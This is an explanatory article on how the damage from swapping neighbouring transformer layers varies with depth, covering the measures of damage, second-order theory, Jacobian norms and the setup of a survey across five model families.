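# How the damage from swapping adjacent transformer layers varies with depth

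## What an adjacent-layer swap is and how its damage is measured

A transformer language model is a stack of layers that run in a fixed order. In an adjacent-layer swap, an experimenter takes a trained model, reverses the order of two neighbouring layers without retraining the model or changing anything else, and measures how much worse its predictions become. Repeating the swap for each neighbouring pair and plotting this damage against depth gives a damage curve.

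People who want smaller models care about that curve because they are looking for layers a model can do without. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, used swaps to pick candidates for removal. People who study models' internals want to know whether depth divides into stages that do different jobs. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, took the response to swaps and deletions as their first evidence for four such stages.

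### From tokens to next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model turns these tokens into a prediction. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a series of layers updates that vector, and an unembedding turns the final vector into a prediction of the next token.

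The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of components in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Swapping layers is possible because they all take in and output vectors of the same size, so any layer can run after any other.

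Each layer (also called a block) has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of what it extracts from their vectors. The feed-forward part, usually abbreviated MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger number of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has components, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back. Before each part comes a normalisation step, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result with learned parameters. If $N$ stands for normalisation and $x$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$, then

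$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(N(x)), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(N(x')).$$

GPT-2, an older family of models from OpenAI, works in this sequence. Pythia, a family that EleutherAI trained for research, runs the two parts in parallel, so that both start from the same $x$. For the definition of a swap the difference does not matter, because in either case the whole layer amounts to

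$$x \;\mapsto\; x + f_\ell(x),$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the layer's total update. (Strictly, $x$ here means the vectors at all positions together, since attention mixes them.)

After the last layer, the unembedding produces one number, the logit $z_v$, for each vocabulary entry $v$. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Nearly all measurements of swap damage start from these probabilities.

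### The swap and its matching deletion

A five-layer model normally runs its layers in the order 1-2-3-4-5. Swapping layers 3 and 4 changes the order to 1-2-4-3-5. A model with $L$ layers has $L-1$ possible swaps, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, so the 12-layer GPT-2 Small has 11 and the 48-layer GPT-2 XL has 47.

Every layer still runs exactly once, with the weights it had before. What changes is the inputs. Layer 4 now receives a stream that lacks layer 3's update, layer 3 receives one that already contains layer 4's, and layer 5 receives the sum of two updates that the model computed from inputs it never had in training. With $x$ as the stream entering the pair, the intact model passes on

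$$x + f_3(x) + f_4\big(x + f_3(x)\big),$$

and the swapped model passes on

$$x + f_4(x) + f_3\big(x + f_4(x)\big).$$

Lad and colleagues compare each swap with a baseline deletion. For the order 1-2-4-3-5, the baseline is 1-2-4-5, where the residual stream skips layer 3 unchanged (usually called zero ablation). This baseline is sensible because layer 4 directly follows layer 2 in both models and produces $x + f_4(x)$, so they differ only in whether layer 3 then runs before layer 5. Layer 3's late update is still worth having if the swap does less damage than the deletion, but the model would be better off without it if the swap does more.

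There are two ways to swap adjacent layers. Lad and colleagues leave the weights in place and change the order in which the program calls the layers. Garcia keeps the order of the slots and exchanges the weights, copying layer 3's weights into slot 4 and layer 4's into slot 3, and calls this "interchange". The two procedures produce the same model if all blocks share one architecture and differ only in their learned weights, as Garcia describes them.

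To see why the condition matters, write a layer as $F(x; a, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is its learned weights and $a$ is everything about its design that training does not change, such as how far back its attention can reach. Reordering execution moves both $a$ and $\theta$, while exchanging weights moves only $\theta$. If the two layers have the same $a$, the results are identical. But suppose that odd-numbered layers attend to the whole preceding text and even-numbered layers only to a short window. Exchanging the weights of any two neighbouring layers would then run weights trained for whole-text attention in a short window, and vice versa. The damage would come from both the wrong order and the wrong kind of attention, and only reordering execution would isolate the effect of order. If the weight matrices had different shapes, the exchange would not be possible at all. Normalisation parameters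 raise a smaller version of the same problem because they have to move with the layer, and Lad and colleagues count them as part of the block that moves.

Terms for swapping layers are used inconsistently. Garcia formally defines "swap-KL distance" for an operation that overwrites one layer with a copy of another, so the copied layer runs twice and the overwritten layer doesn't run at all. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (Bandarkar et al., 2024) uses "layer swapping" for a different procedure, which builds one model from the layers of two separately fine-tuned models.

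### Where the experiment comes from

Researchers first reordered the layers of trained networks in image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 such blocks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, and then deleted blocks at test time. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss in performance at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG, a conventional network without skip connections, reduced performance to chance. Even with ten of its 54 blocks deleted, the ResNet's error rate stayed around 0.2. They argued that ResNets tolerate deletion because data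 can enter or bypass each block, which gives $2^{54}$ routes through the network, and removing one block closes only half of them.

For the reordering experiment, they swapped $k$ randomly chosen pairs of blocks and measured the error as $k$ grew. They left out the blocks that reduce resolution, since only blocks with matching dimensions can be swapped. The swaps put some high-level processing ahead of low-level processing, yet the error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. They found this surprising because it suggests that a trained residual network can, to some extent, be rearranged while in use.

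The 2016 experiment measured disorder by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the blocks are in their original order and falls as more pairs of blocks are out of order. An adjacent swap is the smallest possible disturbance on this scale because it reverses only one pair. With 54 blocks there are 1,431 pairs, so one swap lowers tau from 1 to 0.9986. The experiment varied the amount of disorder and averaged over its location, whereas a damage curve keeps the disorder at its minimum and varies the location. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, later studied reordering in BERT, an early transformer for text, and concluded that its architecture favours layers that tolerate reordering, mainly because of the skip connections.

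### The measures

To measure damage, an experimenter runs the intact and altered models on the same text, so both have the same preceding tokens at every position. At position $t$ of $T$, the intact model's next-token distribution is $p_t$ and the altered model's is $q_t$.

**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

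KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows without bound as the altered model's probability for a token that is likely under the intact model approaches zero. If the altered model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the KL would be at most $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats. The order of the two distributions matters, and Garcia puts the intact model first, as in the formula here.

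**Relative accuracy**, a term from Lad and colleagues, is the share of positions at which the two models have the same most probable token, whether or not that token is correct. Work on model compression usually reports the complement, called the flip rate, which is the share of positions where the top token changes.

**Change in loss** measures damage as the altered model's average loss minus the intact model's. The loss at a position is $-\ln$ of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a rise of 0.1 nats in loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.105.

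**Entropy**, $-\sum_v q_t(v)\ln q_t(v)$, measures how spread out a single distribution is. Its change after a swap helps distinguish two kinds of failure. Entropy rises if the damaged model spreads its probability over many tokens, and falls if the model concentrates it on one token regardless of context.

**Benchmark accuracy** is the share of correct answers on a task such as ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model whose answers are no better than random guesses still scores about 25% on questions with four options.

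A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, is enough to show how the measures differ. The intact model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One alteration changes these probabilities slightly, and a second changes them more.

| | Intact | Mild change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.05 |
| KL from the intact model (nats) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.195 |
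| Top prediction | A | A | B |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.802 | 0.898 | 0.856 |
| Loss if A comes next | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.799 |
| Loss if B comes next | 1.609 | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| Loss if C comes next | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.996 |

For the mild change, the KL is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.1) \approx 0.027$, and the top prediction is still A. The strong change gives a KL of 0.195, about seven times as much, and the top prediction changes to B. But if the text continues with B, the strongly altered model has a lower loss than the intact model (0.693 against 1.609), so the swap has improved the prediction at this position. Entropy rises more under the mild change than under the strong one, so it does not measure distance from the intact model.

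KL is exactly the rise in loss one would expect if the intact model's probabilities were the true ones. For the strong change, weighting the three shifts in loss by those probabilities gives $0.7(0.442) - 0.2(0.916) + 0.1(0.693) \approx 0.195$, which equals the KL. On real text, the intact model's probabilities are only approximately true, so the measured rise in loss can be larger or smaller than the KL.

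### Why the averages can mislead

Published curves show averages over many positions, and quite different patterns can have the same average. Suppose the intact model's probabilities at each of a hundred positions are those in the table. If all hundred undergo the mild change, the mean KL is 0.027 and relative accuracy is 100%. If fourteen undergo the strong change and the rest don't change, the mean KL is again 0.027, but relative accuracy is 86%. If one position has a divergence of 2.7 nats and the rest don't change, the mean KL is also 0.027, and relative accuracy is at least 99%.

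Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined this relation in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. For a given model and text, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of the mean KL, so quadrupling the KL about doubled the flips. This is because a small shift in the logits changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the shift's size, while KL grows with the square of that size. Above about 0.25 nats, the flip rate grew faster than the square root. The flip rate at a given KL varied fourfold across combinations of model and text. On mathematical word problems, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence, the same KL came with fewer flips than on ordinary prose.

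Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL ranked the two in the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs that shared a model and a text, and in 10.8% of pairs that shared neither. Differences in KL between depths on a single damage curve are therefore safer to interpret than differences between curves from separate papers. This may not hold for adjacent swaps, which were not among Felicio's nine kinds of perturbation. The closest kind was layer removal, which was also the only one to depart reliably from the common curve, with about 5% fewer flips than expected from its KL.

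Whether the top token flips also depends on the gap in probability between the intact model's two most likely tokens. Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, of at least half that gap. In the table the gap is 0.5, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.25. The mild change has a total variation of 0.10, too small for any change of that size to flip the prediction, while the strong change exceeds the minimum at 0.30.

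### Two meanings of "accuracy retained"

The claim that a model "retains 80% of its accuracy" after a swap can mean that its top prediction matches the intact model's 80% of the time, or that it keeps 80% of its former score on a task. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "relative accuracy" sounds like a task score but means agreement with the intact model. Lad and colleagues report relative accuracy in their main plots and benchmark scores in an appendix.

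Agreement with the intact model only loosely limits how much a swap can change the share of correct predictions. Suppose the intact model predicts the next token correctly at 40% of positions, and a swap changes its prediction at 20% of positions, leaving relative accuracy at 80%. The share of correct predictions could fall to 20% if every changed prediction was originally right, or rise to 60% if every one was originally wrong and is now right.

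Real models often fall near the middle of such a range, with many changed answers and almost the same score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) separates distance metrics, such as KL and flips, from capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity. It compares six ways of storing a model's weights at lower precision and finds that accuracy on seven benchmarks moved by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so the total share of changed answers was higher. The flips in the two directions roughly cancelled because a model's top answer tends to have a narrower lead when it is wrong, and narrow leads are easier to overturn. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama2-70b's top answer led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability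 when it was correct and 0.43 when it was wrong. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern when they dropped the last layers of Llama2-13b one after another, with MMLU accuracy hardly moving at first while flips rose steadily from the start.

The same amount of disagreement can also affect accuracy very differently, depending on which predictions change. Felicio compared two methods of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, on the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. At the same KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate on mathematical word problems, removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while a method called Wanda raised it by 4.8.

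## What theory predicts when two residual layers change places

Let $A$ and $B$ be the updates of two neighbouring layers, with $A$ the earlier one, and let $x$ be the residual stream entering the pair. The intact model passes on

$$x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)),$$

and the swapped model passes on

$$x + B(x) + A(x + B(x)).$$

Swapping two adjacent residual layers changes only the inputs to their updates, so the damage depends on how much each update changes when the other is added to its input.

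### Why a swap costs less than a deletion when updates are small

Let $J_B$ be the matrix of derivatives of $B$ at $x$ (its Jacobian). Multiplying $J_B$ by a small change in the input gives the resulting change in $B$'s update. Then $B(x + A(x)) \approx B(x) + J_B A(x)$, and likewise $A(x + B(x)) \approx A(x) + J_A B(x)$. Subtracting the swapped output from the intact one cancels $x$, $A(x)$ and $B(x)$, which leaves

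$$J_B A(x) - J_A B(x).$$

These two products are the cross-terms. The swapped model loses $J_B A$, which is $B$'s response to $A$, and gains $J_A B$, which is $A$'s response to $B$. The second response never occurred in training, because $A$ always ran first.

Deleting $A$ leaves $x + B(x)$, so the error is $A(x) + J_B A(x)$. The model loses both $A$'s update and $B$'s response to it.

If both updates are multiplied by a small factor $s$, their derivatives are also multiplied by $s$. Each cross-term is a derivative times an update, so it scales as $s^2$. The error from a swap is therefore second order in the size of the updates, while the error from a deletion is first order. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) proves the swap formula for smooth updates, with a remainder of order $s^3$. The proof covers the attention and feed-forward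 parts of a single layer, but the algebra is the same for two whole layers.

The gap is even wider in KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small shift in the logits. Halving both layers' updates should cut the KL from deleting a layer by a factor of about four and the KL from swapping the two layers by a factor of about sixteen.

Loss behaves a little differently because it can change in direct proportion to a small error. To first order, an update $A$ changes the loss by the inner product of $A$ with the loss gradient, so training favours updates that point against the gradient. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, in every layer of the network it examined, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Deleting a layer therefore removes a first-order improvement in loss, while swapping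 two layers keeps both improvements, apart from second-order corrections.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simple example, the stream has two components and starts at $x = (1, 1)$. Layer $A$ adds $s$ times the second component to the first, and layer $B$ adds $s$ times the first component to the second.

In the trained order, $A$ gives $(1+s,\ 1)$ and $B$ then gives $(1+s,\ 1+s+s^2)$. In the swapped order, $B$ gives $(1,\ 1+s)$ and $A$ then gives $(1+s+s^2,\ 1+s)$. The two outputs differ by $s^2$ in each component, a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,s^2$. Deleting $A$ gives $(1,\ 1+s)$, which is a distance of $s\sqrt{1+s^2}$ from the trained-order output.

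| $s$ | Error from the swap | Error from deleting $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00014 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 4.47 |

At $s = 0.1$ the swap does about a seventh as much damage as the deletion. At $s = 1$ they do equal damage, and above that the swap is worse. Only the size of the two layers' updates changes between the rows. The layers in this example are linear, so the cross-term formula is exact at every $s$. For real layers it is an approximation that fails when updates are large, and in that case the theory no longer guarantees that a swap will do little damage.

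### Counting paths

The count of routes with which Veit and colleagues explained why residual networks tolerate deletion also applies to swaps. It is easiest to see in a linear network, where each update is a matrix times the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, write out the three-layer case:

$$x_3 = x_0 + W_1x_0 + W_2x_0 + W_3x_0 + W_2W_1x_0 + W_3W_1x_0 + W_3W_2x_0 + W_3W_2W_1x_0.$$

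Each of the eight terms is a path that passes through some layers and skips the rest. Deleting layer 1 removes the four terms that contain $W_1$. Swapping layers 1 and 2 keeps all eight terms and only changes $W_2W_1$ to $W_1W_2$ in the two that contain both. With any number of layers, a deletion removes half of all paths, and an adjacent swap reorders the quarter that use both layers.

Veit's group argue that the paths behave like an ensemble, a set of models whose combined output changes little when a few are removed. They describe reordering as removing some paths and adding others that weren't present during training. In their 54-block image classifier, over 95% of paths pass through between 19 and 35 blocks, but the training gradient that a path carries falls exponentially with its length, and paths longer than about 20 blocks contribute almost no gradient.

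Weighting the paths by size recovers the earlier result. If each matrix has size $s$, a path through $k$ layers contributes on the order of $s^k$. Paths through $A$ then make up $s/(1+s)$ of the total weight, and paths through both layers make up $s^2/(1+s)^2$. At $s = 1$, these shares are one half and one quarter, as in the plain count. At $s = 0.1$, they are 9% and 0.8%.

For a real transformer, the count is only an analogy. A non-linear layer doesn't process each part of its input separately, so $B(x + A(x))$ is not $B(x) + B(A(x))$. A three-layer network has three nested updates rather than eight independent terms, and changing one input can alter everything a layer computes. In attention, for instance, $A$'s update can change which tokens $B$ attends to, and therefore which information written by other layers $B$ moves. The count also gives the same half and the same quarter wherever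 the layers sit, so it predicts the same damage at every depth. Any variation with depth has to come from the sizes of the updates and the way they interact.

### Normalisation and the growing stream

A transformer layer normalises its input, which discards the length of the residual stream vector. Doubling that length without changing the vector's direction leaves the layer's update the same. A given small change to the longer vector turns its direction only half as far, so the derivatives of the update with respect to the stream halve.

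This is why the size of an update relative to the stream matters more than its absolute size. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the two updates divided by the length of the stream. Deleting $A$ disturbs the stream by a fraction $a$, and swapping the pair disturbs it by a fraction on the order of $ab$ times a constant that depends on how sharply each layer responds to a change in the stream's direction. If both updates are a tenth as long as the stream, a deletion disturbs it by about 10% and a swap by roughly 1%. The model normalises the stream once more before the unembedding, so the logits also depend on this fractional error.

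The stream tends to grow with depth. As Figliolia and Millidge point out, even an update at right angles to the stream lengthens it, and updates that point partly along it lengthen it faster. Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1 and each update is at right angles to the stream. After 24 layers the stream has length 5, so the next update is 20% as long as the stream, and swapping two such updates disturbs the stream by roughly 4%. After 99 layers these figures fall to 10% and 1%. Under these assumptions, damage from swaps would fall with depth, and faster than damage from deletions.

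Later layers could in principle make up for this with larger updates, but Figliolia and Millidge give two reasons why that is hard. A layer's input is normalised, so a larger output needs larger weights, and weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises large weights. Normalisation also removes the length of each token's residual stream from the layer's input, so the layer can scale its update to that length only on average over tokens.

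Measurements show a less even pattern than this argument suggests. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured relative update sizes in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. The relative sizes were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially in attention, and grew again in the last few layers. If damage depended only on relative update size, swaps in this model would do more damage in the first half than in the second, with a rise at the end.

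The first layer is a special case because the residual stream it reads contains only the embedding. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding, since it moves tokens into the representation that all the other layers use. Swapping the first two layers makes the second layer work on raw embeddings. Arguments that assume small updates don't cover this case, so the theory gives no reason for the damage to stay low, but it predicts little about how large the damage should be.

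### Different reasons for low swap damage

The expression $J_B A - J_A B$ can be small for several reasons, and they mean quite different things about the layers.

The most obvious is that both updates are small. Then each cross-term is small whatever the layers do.

Swapping two layers also leaves the output unchanged if neither update depends on the other. Suppose $A$ doubles the first component of the stream and $B$ doubles the second. From $(1,1)$, both orders give $(2,2)$, although each update is large and deleting $A$ gives $(1,2)$. The independence must hold in both directions, because in the swapped model $A$ runs on a stream that contains $B$'s update.

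The layers may also compute the same update. If $A$ and $B$ are identical, exchanging them changes nothing at all, however large they are.

Finally, the cross-terms can cancel even when the layers differ and affect each other. For example, if $A$ rotates the stream by 20° and $B$ rotates it by 50° in the same plane, the total rotation is 70° in either order. But deleting $A$ leaves the stream 20° short, and replacing $A$ with a copy of $B$ rotates it 30° too far.

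A swap alone can't distinguish these cases, but other interventions on the same pair can. One is to run the layers in parallel, so that both receive $x$ and the output is $x + A(x) + B(x)$. Mudarisov and colleagues show that the error is then $J_B A$ to leading order, which is only one of the two cross-terms.

| Why the swap is cheap | Delete one layer | Overwrite one with the other | Run both in parallel |
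|---|---|---|---|
| Both updates are small | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| Neither update depends on the other | costly | costly | cheap |
| The layers compute the same update | costly | free | costly if the update depends on itself |
| The cross-terms cancel | costly | costly | costly |

"Costly" here assumes that the updates are large and that the model's output depends on them.

Running adjacent layers in parallel does fairly little damage in at least one model. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) ran layers 4 to 29 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B as parallel pairs, and perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.1. Loss therefore rose by 0.38 nats for 13 pairs, or about 0.03 nats per pair if the increases add. So $J_B A$ seems to be small for most neighbours in the middle of this model, which counts against cancellation of large cross-terms as the general explanation.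 Parallel running doesn't test $J_A B$, since no layer receives a later layer's update, but shuffling does. When they put layers 15 to 25 in random order, perplexity again rose only to 9.1, even though the shuffles moved some layers much further than an adjacent swap would. They also found that pruning did more damage than parallel running. That doesn't settle whether the updates are small or independent, because small updates would also produce a first-order increase in loss from pruning and a second-order increase from parallel running.

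Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded the largest relative change in each later layer's update, over all positions and prompts. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the later updates little, but it affected the final predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the layers in the second half do important work largely independently of one another. This experiment, too, measured only how later layers respond to earlier ones.

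Mudarisov's group also tested whether a cross-term measured inside the model predicts damage at its output, but between the attention and feed-forward parts of one layer rather than between two layers. For each layer, they measured how much the feed-forward update changed when its input lacked the attention update. They then ran the two parts in parallel in selected layers. In GPT-2 Large, doing this to the 18 layers where the update changed least raised the loss by 0.02, while doing it to the four layers where it changed most raised the loss by 0.29. This supports the basic mechanism, in which altered inputs do little harm where the responses to them are weak.

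### How later layers change the error

The error leaving the swapped pair passes through every remaining layer before it reaches the prediction. *CRANE* (2026), a paper on merging models, shows that if a small error $e$ in the residual stream enters layer $m$, the error leaving that layer is approximately $(I + J_m)\,e$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The skip connection carries the error forward unchanged, and the layer adds its own response, $J_m e$. The error at the end of the model is therefore approximately the initial error multiplied by the product of these factors for all the remaining layers.

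Small changes to the error compound over many layers. If each of 20 layers stretches the error by 5%, it ends up 2.7 times as large. If each shrinks it by 5%, about 36% of it remains. An error that later layers leave unchanged also becomes smaller relative to the residual stream as the stream grows. Lad and colleagues suggest that robustness in the middle of the model comes from redundancy or from self-repair, in which later layers correct or offset earlier errors. In the formula, self-repair means that $J_m e$ points against $e$. Damage at the output can also be low without self-repair, since the initial error may have been small.

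Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last pair of layers. No later layer can amplify the error from swapping this pair, correct it, spread it to other token positions through attention, or make it relatively smaller by increasing the norm of the residual stream. The damage therefore depends directly on the two cross-terms and on how strongly the unembedding converts them into changes in the logits. Updates grow again in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that these cross-terms can be large.

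### Garcia's measurements of the derivatives

Garcia applies the same first-order analysis in an appendix to explain why interchange usually does less damage than replacement. He writes $g_i$ for the update of layer $i$ and gives the interchange error as $J_i g_{i+1} - J_{i+1} g_i$, the expression derived above with its sign reversed. This is of the order of a derivative times an update, whereas the replacement error, $g_i - g_{i+1}$, is of the order of an update. Garcia reasons that interchange should do less damage if the layers are contractive, meaning that the norm $\|J\|$ is below 1. This norm is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply a small change in its input when producing its update.

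He checked the assumption by estimating the norm for every layer of two 24-layer models, using ten prompts per layer. He numbers the layers from 0.

| Layers | GPT-2 Medium, mean norm | Pythia-410M, mean norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.71 | 14.95 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| 6 to 12 | 1.00 to 1.45 | 1.05 to 1.53 |
| 14 to 20 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 1.26 to 6.46 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 10.63 |
| 23 | 2.18 | 12.31 |

The assumption fails almost everywhere. Only layer 20 of GPT-2 Medium stayed below 1 on all ten prompts, and no layer of Pythia-410M did. In the second half of GPT-2 Medium, the norms drift downwards until near the end, as one would expect if normalisation and a growing stream were the main influence. Pythia-410M's norms rise steeply in its second half, so stream growth can't fully explain them.

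Even if both norms were below 1, that wouldn't guarantee that a swap does less damage than a deletion. The interchange error has two terms and is at most $\|J_{i+1}\|\|g_i\| + \|J_i\|\|g_{i+1}\|$. If both updates have length $a$ and both norms are 0.9, this limit is $1.8a$, while deleting a layer causes an error of about $a$. The norms would have to be below about 0.5 to guarantee less damage from a swap, and no layer's average is that low in either model. Replacement error can't serve as a fixed basis for comparison either, since it can be anywhere between zero and $2a$.

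Lad and colleagues found that swaps in the middle of a model do less damage than deletions, but the norms alone don't explain why. A layer's norm measures its response in its most sensitive direction, whereas the effect of a swap depends on its response in the direction of the neighbour's update. If swaps do little damage where norms are around 1, neighbouring updates must mostly avoid the sensitive directions, or the two layers' responses must partly cancel.

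Garcia recognises that a small interchange error doesn't require contractive layers, and he describes two other ways it could arise. In the first, the layers have nearly the same updates and the same derivatives, so the cross-terms cancel. He proposes this for layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 Medium. This explanation requires the layers to agree across a neighbourhood of inputs, because two updates can coincide at one input and still have different derivatives. In the second, which he suggests only as a possibility for some models, the updates differ but the cross-terms still nearly cancel. Replacement would then do a lot of damage, while interchange would do little. The appendix reports the norms of the derivatives but not the cross-terms, so both explanations remain untested.

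He also suggests that errors fade in later layers when the norms are below 1 and grow when they are above 1. Because of the skip connection, however, the norm alone doesn't determine whether an error grows. For example, $J = 0.5I$ and $J = -0.5I$ both have a norm of 0.5, but the first increases an error by half at each layer and the second reduces it by half. High norms, such as those in the second half of Pythia-410M, leave more room for amplification but don't show that it happens. GPT-2 Medium's much lower norms at the last pair are consistent with Lad and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 models largely keep their predictions after that swap, while some other models fail badly.

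### Does low damage mean that layers commute?

Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Because swapping layers in the middle of a model does less damage than deleting them, Lad and colleagues infer that "certain operations within the forward pass are commutative", though they say this needs further experiments.

The comparison with deletion can't support that inference alone. The effect of a swap is second order in the updates and the effect of a deletion is first order, so swapping any two layers with small enough updates will do less damage than deletion. The layers in the two-dimensional example don't commute at any value of $s$ above zero, yet at $s = 0.1$ the swap still does only one-seventh as much damage as the deletion.

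Layers that nearly commute can still hold enough information to recover their order. In *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Park (2026) reassembled a trained 48-block residual network from its separate pieces. The network was a small one for numerical data, with no attention or normalisation. Park notes that two blocks with small updates approximately commute, with an error on the order of the product of the updates' sizes. He still recovered the exact original order by sorting the blocks roughly, then repeatedly going through all 47 neighbouring pairs and keeping each swap that reduced the error. From three different starting orders, this procedure ended with the output matching the original exactly. Just before the final swap in each run, when one neighbouring pair was still reversed, the mean squared error was between 0.00005 and 0.00022 on normalised outputs. This corresponds to a typical error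 of about 0.01, which is tiny but was enough to identify the right order.

Testing for commutation directly means comparing the two orders where the pair ends, before later layers have altered the difference. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) includes code for such a measure. It runs two maps $F$ and $G$ in both orders on a batch of residual streams and computes the norm $\|F(G(X)) - G(F(X))\|$. On its own this number has the same weakness as the output damage, since it is also small when the updates are small. Dividing by the size of the cross-terms removes that ambiguity:

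$$\frac{\|J_B A - J_A B\|}{\|J_B A\| + \|J_A B\|}.$$

The ratio is near 0 when two layers affect each other but their order hardly matters. In the two-dimensional example, it is 0.71 at every $s$, while the swap error falls from 1.41 at $s = 1$ to 0.014 at $s = 0.1$. If both cross-terms are zero, the ratio is undefined, and the layers commute to this order of approximation because neither affects the other.

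## The main survey: swapping every neighbouring pair in five model families

The theory does not determine the shape of the damage curve, because the shape depends on how large the updates are at each depth and how strongly neighbouring layers respond to each other. Lad and colleagues measured it by swapping each neighbouring pair and deleting each layer in turn, in models of different sizes and designs.

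Lad and colleagues presented the first version of the survey at a workshop in 2024. It covered GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's small Phi models. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the revised version published at the NeurIPS conference, added Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

### Models, text and procedure

| Model | Parameters | Layers | One layer's share of the depth | Parameters divided by layers |
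|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 12 | 8.3% | 10M |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 | 4.2% | 15M |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | 2.8% | 22M |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 2.1% | 31M |
| Pythia 410M | 410M | 24 | 4.2% | 17M |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 4.2% | 58M |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8B | 32 | 3.1% | 88M |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | 3.1% | 216M |
| Phi 1 | 1.3B | 24 | 4.2% | 54M |
| Phi 1.5 | 1.3B | 24 | 4.2% | 54M |
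| Phi 2 | 2.7B | 32 | 3.1% | 84M |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 16 | 6.3% | 63M |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 28 | 3.6% | 107M |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5B | 24 | 4.2% | 21M |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 28 | 3.6% | 54M |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3B | 36 | 2.8% | 83M |

The last column overstates the size of a layer somewhat, since the totals include the embedding.

Lad and colleagues report benchmark scores for all sixteen models, which together have 428 possible swaps. They report KL divergence, relative accuracy and change in entropy only for the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which together have 224 possible swaps and 232 layers to delete. The findings about agreement with the intact model, and about what the damaged predictions look like, therefore come from only these two families.

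Lad and colleagues tested the models on one million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large text collection that EleutherAI assembled for training language models. They chose it so that the material would be familiar to both Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, and GPT-2, whose training data was similar to the Pile's web text. They ran the full million tokens through every altered version. The swaps took about eight hours per model, and the deletions took about the same.

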